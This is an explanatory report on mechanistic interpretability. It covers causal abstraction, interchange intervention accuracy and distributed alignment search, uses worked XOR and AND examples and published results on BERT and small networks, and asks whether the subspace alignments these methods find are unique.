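# Matching algorithms to subspaces of neural network activations, and why the match is often not unique

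## What does it mean for a network to implement an algorithm?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. Training adjusts the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, until the network does well on examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and intermediate result, but a list of millions of numbers does not explain how the network arrives at its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations in the form of algorithms that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the field's subject to what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of analysis, which lies between the biochemistry of a brain and observable behaviour.

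In one method, a researcher guesses an algorithm that would solve the task and looks for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. The researcher then changes the activations in those places to see whether the output changes as it would if the algorithm were running there. The test often succeeds in more than one place, or for more than one algorithm. Whether that is a problem depends on what a successful test establishes, which requires some definitions to explain.

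### Networks and algorithms in the same form

A network computes in layers. In the notation of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025), it maps the input $x$ to a vector of numbers $h_1 = f_0(x)$, computes each later vector from the one before it by $h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell)$, and finally assigns a probability to every possible output. The most probable output is the network's answer. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the activations of layer $\ell$ for that input. Each number belongs to one neuron, so the activations of a layer of 16 neurons form a point in a 16-dimensional space.

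A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. The simplest case is a single neuron, which is one direction along one axis, but a network can also spread one piece of information across several neurons. Suppose that two neurons have the activations (3, 1) on one input and (0, 2) on another, and that later layers use only their sum, which is 4 for the first input and 2 for the second. This information lies along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), and neither neuron holds it alone. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks in general encode information in linear subspaces of their activations.

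The candidate algorithm must also be stated precisely, and this can be done with a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of others. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables affect no other variables, and the rest are intermediate. For example, one algorithm for XOR ("one or the other but not both") has inputs A and B, intermediate variables "A or B" and "A and B", and an output that is 1 when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

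An intervention on a causal model replaces the mechanism of some variable with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, one can set "A or B" to true, whatever A and B are, and see what the algorithm would then output. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and layer functions as its mechanisms. So whether a network implements an algorithm is a question about two causal models, one with very many variables and one with only a few.

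### Why equal outputs are not enough

A network that implements an algorithm must give the same outputs as the algorithm, but matching outputs alone doesn't show which algorithm it implements, because many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, you can add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, or by adding the last two and then the first, and the total is the same for every input. Similarly, XOR can be written as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which gives the same outputs as the formula above but uses different intermediate variables.

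Trained networks can likewise give right answers without reaching them in a particular way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, on a task of logical inference between pairs of English sentences. In one condition, they added training examples designed around a candidate algorithm. Accuracy on the task was consistently excellent, but when the researchers intervened on the network's activations, its outputs very rarely matched those of the algorithm under the same intervention. The network had learned the relationship between inputs and outputs from the extra examples without acquiring the algorithm's intermediate variable at the tested location.

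Researchers can also read the activations without changing them, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some quantity from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a toy network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output. They also compare probes with interventions in a BERT model trained on the same sort of inference task. The information they look for is the logical relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases, meaning the noun and any adjective but not "every" or "no" ("odd idea" and "idea", for example). Probes could recover this relation at nearly all the locations tested, while interventions found only a few where it affected the answer.

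### Interchange interventions

If reading a network's activations is too weak a test, one has to overwrite them. But nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for "the sum of the first two numbers is 9", so Geiger and colleagues take the pattern from another run of the same network. In their example, a network outputs $x + y + z$, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$ at some location. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm outputs 6. If its intermediate sum is replaced with the sum from a source input (4, 5, 6), which is 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network in the same way, one records the activations at the proposed location on the source input, then overwrites that location with them while running the base input. If the location does hold $x + y$, the network should also output 12.

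This is an interchange intervention: run a base input while one variable or subspace takes the value it had on a source input. For a group of neurons it amounts to copying their activations across. For a general subspace $U$ one exchanges only the part of the activation vector that lies in $U$. With $P$ as the projection onto $U$, and $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ as the activations on base and source, the new vector is

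$$h' = h(b) - P\,h(b) + P\,h(s).$$

In the two-neuron example, with (3, 1) as base and (0, 2) as source, replacing the base's component along the diagonal with the source's gives (2, 0). The sum changes from 4 to the source's 2, and the difference between the neurons stays at 2.

Write $N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on base $b$ after this exchange, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output on $b$ when its variable $V$ takes the value it has on $s$. A single agreement between the two proves little, so one repeats the exercise over a set $D$ of base-source pairs and records how often they agree:

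$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{U \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

The bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An alignment assigns the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, and it is perfect when its IIA is 1.

Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally, as an expected value over whatever probability distribution of interventions the researcher chooses, so the score depends on that choice. If the base and source are always the same input, the exchange changes nothing and IIA measures only agreement on outputs, which has already proved too weak a test.

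### XOR, all sixteen pairs

XOR has four possible inputs, so we can check all 16 ordered pairs of base and source. One algorithm computes XOR from "A or B" and "A and B". If we replace the value of "A or B" on the base with its value on the source, the algorithm outputs 1 exactly when "A or B" is true on the source and "A and B" is false on the base.

| Base (A, B) | No exchange | Source 00 | Source 01 | Source 10 | Source 11 |
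|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"A and B" is false for three bases and "A or B" is true for three sources, so the algorithm outputs 1 for nine pairs. The most informative pair is base 00 with source 11. XOR is 0 for both inputs, but the hybrid outputs 1 because it combines the source's "A or B" with the base's "A and B".

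Now suppose that a researcher picks a subspace that has no effect on the output of a network that solves XOR. Exchanging its contents changes nothing, so the network still returns the XOR of the base input. Comparing the "no exchange" column with the rest of each row gives one agreement for base 00, three each for 01 and 10, and four for 11. The useless subspace therefore gets 11 out of 16, an IIA of about 0.69.

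The reason is that exchanging "A or B" often leaves the algorithm's output unchanged too, and on those pairs a dead subspace automatically matches the algorithm. So we should compare IIA with a no-effect baseline, which for a network that solves the task is the share of pairs on which the exchange leaves the algorithm's output unchanged. This differs from the rate of guessing, since a network that always answered 1 would score only 9 out of 16. We can calculate the no-effect baseline from the algorithm and the list of pairs without running the network. It depends on which pairs are in the list, so if every base were 11, the dead subspace would score 1.

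Geiger and colleagues used a remedy of this kind in their 2021 paper. They called a pair impactful if the exchange changes the algorithm's output, and they counted a result as a success only if it included some impactful pairs. Five of the 16 XOR pairs are impactful: base 00 with each of the other three inputs as source, and bases 01 and 10 with source 00. Exchanging the dead subspace gives the wrong output for all five.

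However, looking only at impactful pairs would be a mistake. Suppose a subspace holds the network's finished answer, so that after the exchange the network outputs the XOR of the source. This subspace does not hold "A or B", but it agrees with the algorithm on four of the five impactful pairs, failing only on base 00 with source 11. Over all 16 pairs it scores 11, the same as the dead subspace, because it also changes the output in cases where the output should not change, such as base 01 with source 11. The two counts reveal different errors, and a subspace that plays the role of "A or B" has to match the algorithm on every pair.

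Such a subspace is easy to build by hand. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, A + B)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, A + B - 1)$, by outputting 1 when $h_1 - 2h_2$ exceeds one half. Exchanging $h_1$ reproduces the table above in all 16 cells, so $h_1$ aligns perfectly with "A or B". The neuron can be 0, 1 or 2, while the variable is only true or false, so the alignment treats both 1 and 2 as "true". $h_2$ matches "A and B" in the same way.

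### Causal abstraction

What the 16 comparisons check piecemeal is a relation between causal models that philosophers and computer scientists had defined before anyone applied it to neural networks. Causal abstraction holds between a detailed model and a simpler one when interventions on the two have matching effects. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the idea as two routes to the same place. Start with an intervention on the detailed model. One route carries it out there, lets the model run, and translates the resulting state into the terms of the simple model. The other route translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model under it. If both routes always end in the same state, mathematicians say that the diagram of the two routes commutes. In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the low-level model (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level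 one (the algorithm),

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $i$ is a low-level intervention, $\mathrm{Solve}$ returns the values of all the variables after the model has run, $\tau$ translates states, and $\omega$ translates interventions. In the handmade XOR network, suppose the input is 00 and we set $h_1$ to 2. Running the network gives $h_2 = 0$ and output 1, which translates to "A or B" true, "A and B" false, and output 1. If we translate the intervention first, we set "A or B" to true in the algorithm, which on input 00 leaves "A and B" false and also gives output 1.

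The equation alone permits too much. Beckers and Halpern started from a definition by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), called exact transformation, and found that two models with nothing in common could each be an exact transformation of the other if all the probability was on a single setting of the inputs and the only allowed intervention was to do nothing. They therefore tightened the definition in steps. The translation of states must determine the translation of interventions, so that nobody can choose the two separately to force a match, and it must reach every state of the simple model. Strong abstraction adds that every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the low-level model. Constructive abstraction, the strictest version, also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate groups, one for each variable in the simple model, possibly with a remainder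 that the simple model ignores. In one of their examples, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the simple model keeps only each group's total.

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and it has largely remained central in later theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion and singles out AI models as an application. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, apart from some minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive, so requiring separate groups seems to add a real restriction.

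Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in 2021, using groups of neurons as the low-level groups. They stated a hypothesis as a causal model, searched for an alignment, and verified it with interchange interventions. They did not expect the equation to hold on every input of a real task. For BERT, they took 1,000 examples, ran the exchange on all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every pair agreed in both directions. IIA is a simpler way to grade partial success. It differs from the graded definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, which uses the largest discrepancy between the two models over all interventions. By that measure, the dead subspace in the XOR example is wrong about some pairs, and its eleven agreements do not improve its grade.

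Practice differs from the theory in two ways that affect what a score can show. First, constructive abstraction sorts neurons into groups, but a variable may lie along a direction that spans several neurons. Researchers usually handle this by applying an invertible function, the alignment map, to the activations and grouping the transformed coordinates instead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a linear alignment map by gradient descent. Second, the commuting condition concerns whole states and, in its strong form, every intervention on the algorithm. IIA compares only final outputs and uses only values that some actual input produces, a restriction that Sutter and colleagues include in their definition of what practitioners test. A perfect IIA is therefore evidence for a somewhat weaker relation than the one Beckers and Halpern defined.

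### Two strategies and two kinds of uniqueness

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) distinguish two strategies for finding an algorithm in a network, "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In where-then-what, researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network's graph of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour of interest by itself. They score a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. After finding a circuit, they ask what each of its components computes. In what-then-where, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for subspaces that align with its variables, using IIA to measure the alignment.

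Searching for a circuit first relies on estimates of how much each component contributes, because nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a large network. Interpreting the components that the search keeps then usually takes some human judgment. Starting from an algorithm gives a precise prediction for every base-source pair, but somebody has to think of the algorithm first. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test, and testing some algorithms doesn't show whether others would match. The rest of this report covers the what-then-where strategy, which starts from an algorithm.

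Méloux and colleagues ask whether the criteria guarantee that such a search, if it succeeds, finds the only algorithm the network runs and the only place where the network runs it. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data, under the model's assumptions, allow only one value for each parameter. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria of validity. They count it as a failure when explanations of the same behaviour, reached by the same method, disagree about what happens inside the network. Explanations at different levels of detail, or of different behaviours, can differ without being a problem because they can all be true together.

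For the what-then-where strategy, such a disagreement can concern the algorithm or the location. Two different causal models might both align perfectly with one network. In the handmade XOR network, the test does exclude one rival, the second formula for XOR. That formula needs a variable for "A and not B", which is true for one of the inputs 01 and 10 and false for the other. Both inputs produce the same hidden activations (1 and 0), so no subspace of the hidden layer can hold that variable. Trained networks rarely exclude rivals so clearly, and when Méloux and colleagues searched small ones exhaustively, more than one algorithm often passed. The question about location is whether one algorithm can align perfectly with several different subspaces. If it can, the account of the steps still stands, but the claim about where they happen is unsettled, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor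 or edit the variable. The two problems can also occur separately, since a network may admit one algorithm in many places or many algorithms with one place each.

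## How is a matching subspace searched for?

In the handmade XOR network, each hidden neuron matched one variable of the algorithm, so testing the neurons one at a time would have found the alignment. A trained network may use several neurons for one variable, in which case a researcher has to test groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how long it would take to test every group. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16, so at roughly one second per test the search would take 19 years. The estimate for groups of 32 out of the 768 activations in one BERT vector was $2 \times 10^{58}$ seconds.

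Brute-force searches test only a small sample of the candidate subspaces. Geiger and colleagues used 32 blocks of adjacent neurons in the small network and five in BERT. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so adjacent neurons are no more likely than others to encode the same variable.

### A variable that no group of neurons holds

A complete search could fail too, because it considers only whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes A AND B from two hidden neurons. To two decimal places,

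$$h_1 = 0.94A - 0.34B, \qquad h_2 = 0.34A + 0.94B,$$

and the network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The candidate algorithm stores A in a variable $V_1$, stores B in a variable $V_2$, and outputs $V_1$ AND $V_2$.

| Input (A, B) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 01 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 11 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

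Suppose that $h_1$ holds $V_1$, and take 01 as the base and 11 as the source. The algorithm takes $V_1 = 1$ from the source, keeps $V_2 = 1$ from the base, and outputs "true". In the network, the exchange sets $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The network and the algorithm agree on the other 15 pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.94 against a no-effect baseline of 0.75. They agree on only 11 pairs when $h_2$ is exchanged and 12 when both neurons are, so no group of neurons aligns perfectly with $V_1$.

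The network still represents A and B separately. Changing A from 0 to 1 always adds (0.94, 0.34) to the activations, and changing B from 0 to 1 always adds (−0.34, 0.94). These directions are perpendicular, and each is 20° from a neuron's axis.

### Exchanging activations along a direction

To exchange A without touching B, we need to move the base's activations towards the source's, but only along A's direction. The exchange formula from the previous section does this. With its terms regrouped, it reads

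$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $P$ projects onto the chosen subspace. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the projection of a vector $d$ is $(u \cdot d)\,u$, which is the part of $d$ that lies along $u$.

With 01 as the base, 10 as the source, and $u = (0.94, 0.34)$, the difference between the two activation vectors is (0.94, 0.34) − (−0.34, 0.94) = (1.28, −0.60). Its component along $u$ is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00, so we add $u$ once to the base's activations and get $h'$ = (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm also outputs "true", since it combines A = 1 from the source with B = 1 from the base. This pair, on which $h_1$ failed, now works, and so do all the others, so $u$ aligns perfectly with $V_1$.

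A $k$-dimensional subspace can be described by $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. If these are the columns of a matrix $W$, the projection onto the subspace is $P = WW^\top$. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) writes the exchange in this form. Rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change $P$, so the exchange depends only on the subspace.

### Distributed alignment search

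In the AND network we could read the right direction off the weights. In a large network nobody can, so the direction has to come from a search. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced for this purpose, replaces the list of candidate groups with a rotation that a computer can adjust a little at a time. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a location. In a language model this means a layer and a token position, because the model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate activation vector for each token at every layer.
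2. Choose a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable, and start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix $R$. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by $R$.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
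5. Rotate back with $R^{-1}$, put the result in place of the base's activations, and let the network finish its computation.
6. Run the algorithm on the same base with its variable set to the value from the source, and compare the two outputs.
7. Adjust $R$ slightly so that the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with new pairs.

Steps 3 to 5 compute the one-line formula, because the two rotations together leave the unexchanged coordinates as they were. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only which part of the activations the exchange replaces.

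The adjustment in step 7 is gradient descent: the computer works out how a small change in each entry of $R$ would affect an error measure, called the loss, and takes a small step that reduces it. DAS uses the cross-entropy loss. Write $p_R(y \mid b, s)$ for the probability that the network assigns to output $y$ on base $b$ after the exchange with source $s$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \log p_R\big(A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \mid b, s\big).$$

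The loss is small when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, sums the loss over tokens when the answer has more than one.

Researchers train with a loss rather than with IIA, because IIA changes in jumps. In the AND network, as the direction turns away from the axis of $h_1$, IIA is 15 out of 16 from 0° to just under 14°, and 16 out of 16 from there to about 23°. A small turn usually leaves IIA unchanged, so it can't be used to choose which way to turn. The loss changes smoothly, but a direction with a lower loss can have a lower IIA. If we treat $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ as the log-odds that the network assigns to "true", the average loss over the 16 pairs is 0.377 at 10°, where one pair still fails, and 0.384 at 20°, where all of them pass. Researchers therefore report IIA, measured on pairs that they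 kept out of the training.

If an algorithm has two intermediate variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and training uses up to two source inputs at once, one for each variable. Geiger and colleagues also searched inside a subspace they had already found, to see whether it split into parts holding simpler variables, such as the identity of a single word.

Training took about 8 minutes for the small network and 18 for BERT, by their estimates. Larger matrices take more computation to train. Rotating one vector of 512 activations takes about 260,000 parameters, and rotating the vectors of all BERT's tokens together would take about 15 billion, so they searched only at the token whose vector BERT uses for its final classification. Current implementations avoid training most of these parameters. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search learns only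 the $k$ directions to be exchanged, because the rest of the rotation doesn't affect the result.

Gradient descent can also get stuck at a rotation that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result.

### Learning the number of dimensions

If $k$ is too small, the subspace may hold only part of the variable. If it is too large, the exchange also transfers other information. Exchanging both neurons of the AND network got only 12 pairs right because, with $k = 2$, the exchange transfers the source's B along with its A.

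*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over $k$. In practice, researchers try a few values, such as the 16, 22 and 32 compared in *Beyond the Readout*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that a thorough search would need 1,024 training runs for a vector of 1,024 activations. Trying only a few values, however, risks missing real structure.

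Their alternative, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ along with the rotation. It lines up the rotated coordinates from 1 to $d$ and gives each variable a block with a lower boundary $b_j$ and an upper boundary $b_{j+1}$. A hard boundary would cause the same problem as IIA, since moving it slightly would usually change nothing. So Boundless DAS uses a soft mask, which gives coordinate $i$ the weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

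The exchange then mixes the two inputs in proportion to the mask:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1 - m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Say the boundaries are 0 and 4. With the temperature $\beta$ at 1, coordinate 3 gets a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 5 still gets 0.27, so both affect the loss and the boundary can move either way. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weights are practically 1 and 0. Training starts with a soft mask and gradually lowers $\beta$. For the final evaluation, every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary subspace exchange again.

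Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters and 4,096 activations for each token at each layer. They still required two variables of the same algorithm to have blocks of equal size.

### Choosing the location

Boundless DAS still searches one location at a time. A language model with 30 layers has 1,500 locations on a 50-token prompt, and researchers often narrow the choice with a rule of thumb, such as looking at the last token of a name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens. Its inputs are a written description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on the base and source prompts. In the paper's example, where the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", the second network should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris",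 so that the language model continues with "France" after the exchange.

For every token in the base prompt, the second network computes a weight for each token in the source prompt and one more for leaving the base token alone. During training the weights can be fractions, and the exchange uses a weighted mixture of activation vectors. The second network also adjusts the subspace. It produces a vector $v$ and reflects a learned set of directions with the matrix

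$$I - \frac{2\,vv^\top}{v^\top v},$$

known as a Householder transformation, which keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular. Since $v$ depends on the description and on both prompts, the subspace can differ from one pair to the next, whereas DAS has to find a single subspace that works for all pairs.

This freedom allows solutions that reveal little about the language model. Sun and colleagues trained on RAVEL, a benchmark in which some prompts ask about the attribute that the exchange should change, and others ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. If a second network could see which attribute the prompt asked about, it could choose an effective location in the first case and an ineffective one in the second, and score well without finding the attribute. They prevented this by hiding that part of the base prompt from the second network.

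The fractional weights could also produce high scores from mixtures of tokens that never occur in an ordinary exchange. Sun and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for spreading one source token over several base tokens, and compared three strengths of it. All three versions scored about 94% when they could mix tokens. When the evaluation allowed only one-to-one pairs, the version without a penalty no longer performed adequately. The version with the heaviest penalty had learned to blend all the vectors, and it failed entirely. Both had relied on mixtures for their high scores.

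HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as the DAS variant it was compared with, and some choices are still made by hand. The layer was chosen by comparing results across layers, and the number of dimensions was set to 128 after trying sizes between 32 and 2,048.

Chang and colleagues find the location with less computation and no training. They exchange activations at each candidate site and record how the output probabilities change over a set of pairs. They also exchange each of the algorithm's variables and record how the algorithm's output changes. They then match variables to sites with similar changes using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the smallest total mismatch. The best sites can serve as an alignment directly, or DAS can then search for a subspace there. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, running DAS everywhere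 took about 510 minutes. The guided version took 25 minutes, and its average IIA was only two percentage points lower.

### Maps other than rotations

An alignment map doesn't have to be a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses any invertible matrix $M$. If $D$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the exchange becomes

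$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + M^{-1} D M\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This has the same form as before, with $M^{-1}DM$ as the projection, but the part that stays no longer has to be perpendicular to the part that moves, so the search can choose the two separately. For example, a network might store two related variables along directions 60° apart, and a rotation could not give each its own coordinate.

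With a non-linear map $f$, the exchange applies $f$ to both vectors, swaps coordinates, and applies the inverse:

$$h' = f^{-1}\big(f(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,[\,f(h_{\text{source}}) - f(h_{\text{base}})\,]\big).$$

With a non-linear map, the direction in which the activations move can depend on where they start, so the map can follow a variable that lies along a curve. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DAS would work with such maps in principle, but they expected the maps to be hard to train and thought networks were unlikely to need them. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains such a map on pairs of prompts in which only one prompt has a certain feature.

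Two non-linear variants of DAS also entered a 2025 competition built on the MIB benchmark. One passed the activations through a small neural network during training, and the other only through tanh, which squeezes large values. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that both beat plain DAS by 8 to 12 percentage points on three attributes of cities in Llama-3.1 8B, though the tanh version gained nothing on the carry in addition. They warn that a flexible map might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls. Sutter and colleagues prove that this can happen with the reversible networks they use as alignment maps, as a later section explains.

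### What the analyst still decides

All these methods require someone to write down an algorithm first. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that DAS, Boundless DAS and HyperDAS all get their target outputs by running this hypothesised algorithm, and proposes a different kind of target so that the analyst wouldn't have to write one. To study Alpaca, Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that each correctly decide whether a price lies between two bounds. For example, one checks the lower bound first, and another compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval. Researchers can use IIA to rank these four algorithms, but not to compare them with algorithms that nobody has proposed.

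The analyst can use the score to compare the layers, positions and dimensions that the search covered. Wu and colleagues searched in 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, so they have no scores for the other 25. As a check, they also searched at the token just before the price, where the search should find nothing because the model cannot yet have compared the price with anything. Picking the best of many searches biases its score upward, because some of them will score well on a given set of pairs by luck. Chang and colleagues remove this bias by using one set of pairs for the search, a second for picking the winner and a third for the reported score.

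The pairs, often called counterfactual data, are harder to check. The analyst decides which inputs to combine. Testing on new pairs shows whether the subspace works beyond the training examples, but the new pairs usually come from the same generator as the old ones. If the generator never produces a certain kind of input, the alignment can fail on that kind without lowering the score. The balance of the pairs also matters, as the no-effect baseline showed for XOR. In a task where the network has to compare two pairs of objects, Chang and colleagues therefore report separate scores for input pairs on which the variable changes and input pairs on which it stays the same.

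The analyst also can't use the score to decide how flexible a map to allow. A more flexible map includes the simpler ones as special cases, so with enough training it should fit the training pairs at least as well, whether or not the network works that way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) contrasts DAS with methods such as probes, which choose directions by fitting the activations. DAS fits the effect of the intervention, and its loss keeps falling as that effect grows. Training therefore favours any direction that pushes the output towards the algorithm's answer, including one that the network does not normally use. A later section covers the dispute over whether this happens in practice.

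A low score is ambiguous too. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition. They trained on 1,024 pairs in two versions of a model, picked the best of three starting points, and tested on 64 new pairs. The exchange produced the right answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. The models may not hold the carry in a linear subspace at the chosen layer and token, or the search may have missed it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that when a search finds no alignment, the search itself may have failed.

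## What has the search found in trained networks?

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS in 2023 on BERT and on a small network that compares objects. In both, the best alignment had an IIA of 1.00. Later searches have covered many more variables in larger language models, with IIA ranging from chance to perfect.

### Two perfect scores with different contents

The small network solves a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. It receives four objects and computes whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, so the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a vector of four random numbers, and the network has three layers of 16 neurons. It gives the right answer even for objects that were not in its training data.

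The main candidate algorithm works out whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. Take (A, A, B, C) as the base, for which the answer is "false", and (D, E, F, F) as the source. If the algorithm takes the left result from the source, neither pair matches any more, so it outputs "true". Geiger and colleagues also tested two other algorithms that solve the task. One stores only the left result. The other stores only the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. With eight dimensions for each variable, they obtained these scores:

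| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left result and right result | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left result only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A score near 0.50 is chance here, and the figures come from the training pairs.

The algorithm that includes both results aligned perfectly in layer 1. Its two blocks of eight dimensions fill that layer, but much smaller blocks did almost as well, scoring 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one. Whole neurons did much worse, scoring 0.60 when chosen by brute-force search and 0.73 when chosen for being closest to the learned directions. In layers 2 and 3 the scores fall towards chance, probably because the network has by then merged the two results into its answer.

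The left result alone should score about 1.00 rather than 0.90, because half of the perfect alignment is a subspace for it. The separate search did not find that subspace, so the ten-point gap came from the search and is not evidence about the network.

A subspace can pass the test for the left result whether the network has already compared the two objects and kept only the result, or still stores both objects and compares them in a later layer. In the second case, the exchange carries over both of the source's objects, and the later comparison gives the source's result. To tell these cases apart, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the left result's subspace, looking for a part that held the first object's identity. The best score was 0.51, and they concluded that the network had kept the result without the objects.

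The same check came out differently in BERT. There the task was to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs from it in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. A negation reverses the direction: "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail that they are not playing instruments. The candidate algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 0.67 in layer 7, 1.00 in layer 9 and 0.86 in layer 11. The closest alignment with whole neurons scored 0.51. (The paper's brute-force scores for BERT repeat those for the small network digit for digit, which may be a copying error.)

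When Geiger and colleagues searched inside the entailment subspace at layer 9, they found that it split almost perfectly into a part for each word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98 depending on its size. Suppose the words are "taxi" and "car" in the base, and "dog" and "animal" in the source. Both pairs have the same relation, so replacing the base's relation with the source's changes nothing. But if the subspace stores the two words separately, replacing only the first leaves the network comparing "dog" with "car", and the entailment should disappear. A subspace that held only "entails" or "does not entail" would have no part that could be replaced to produce this effect.

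A perfect score for the entailment variable showed that the contents of the subspace determine the relation, and that later layers respond to those contents as the algorithm responds to its variable. A pair of stored words meets both conditions, so the score did not show that BERT had worked out the entailment by layer 9. Someone who edited the "entailment" subspace would be replacing words. Describing the subspace as storing entailment is compatible with describing it as storing words, since one description is a more detailed version of the other, but they differ on which step of the computation has already happened.

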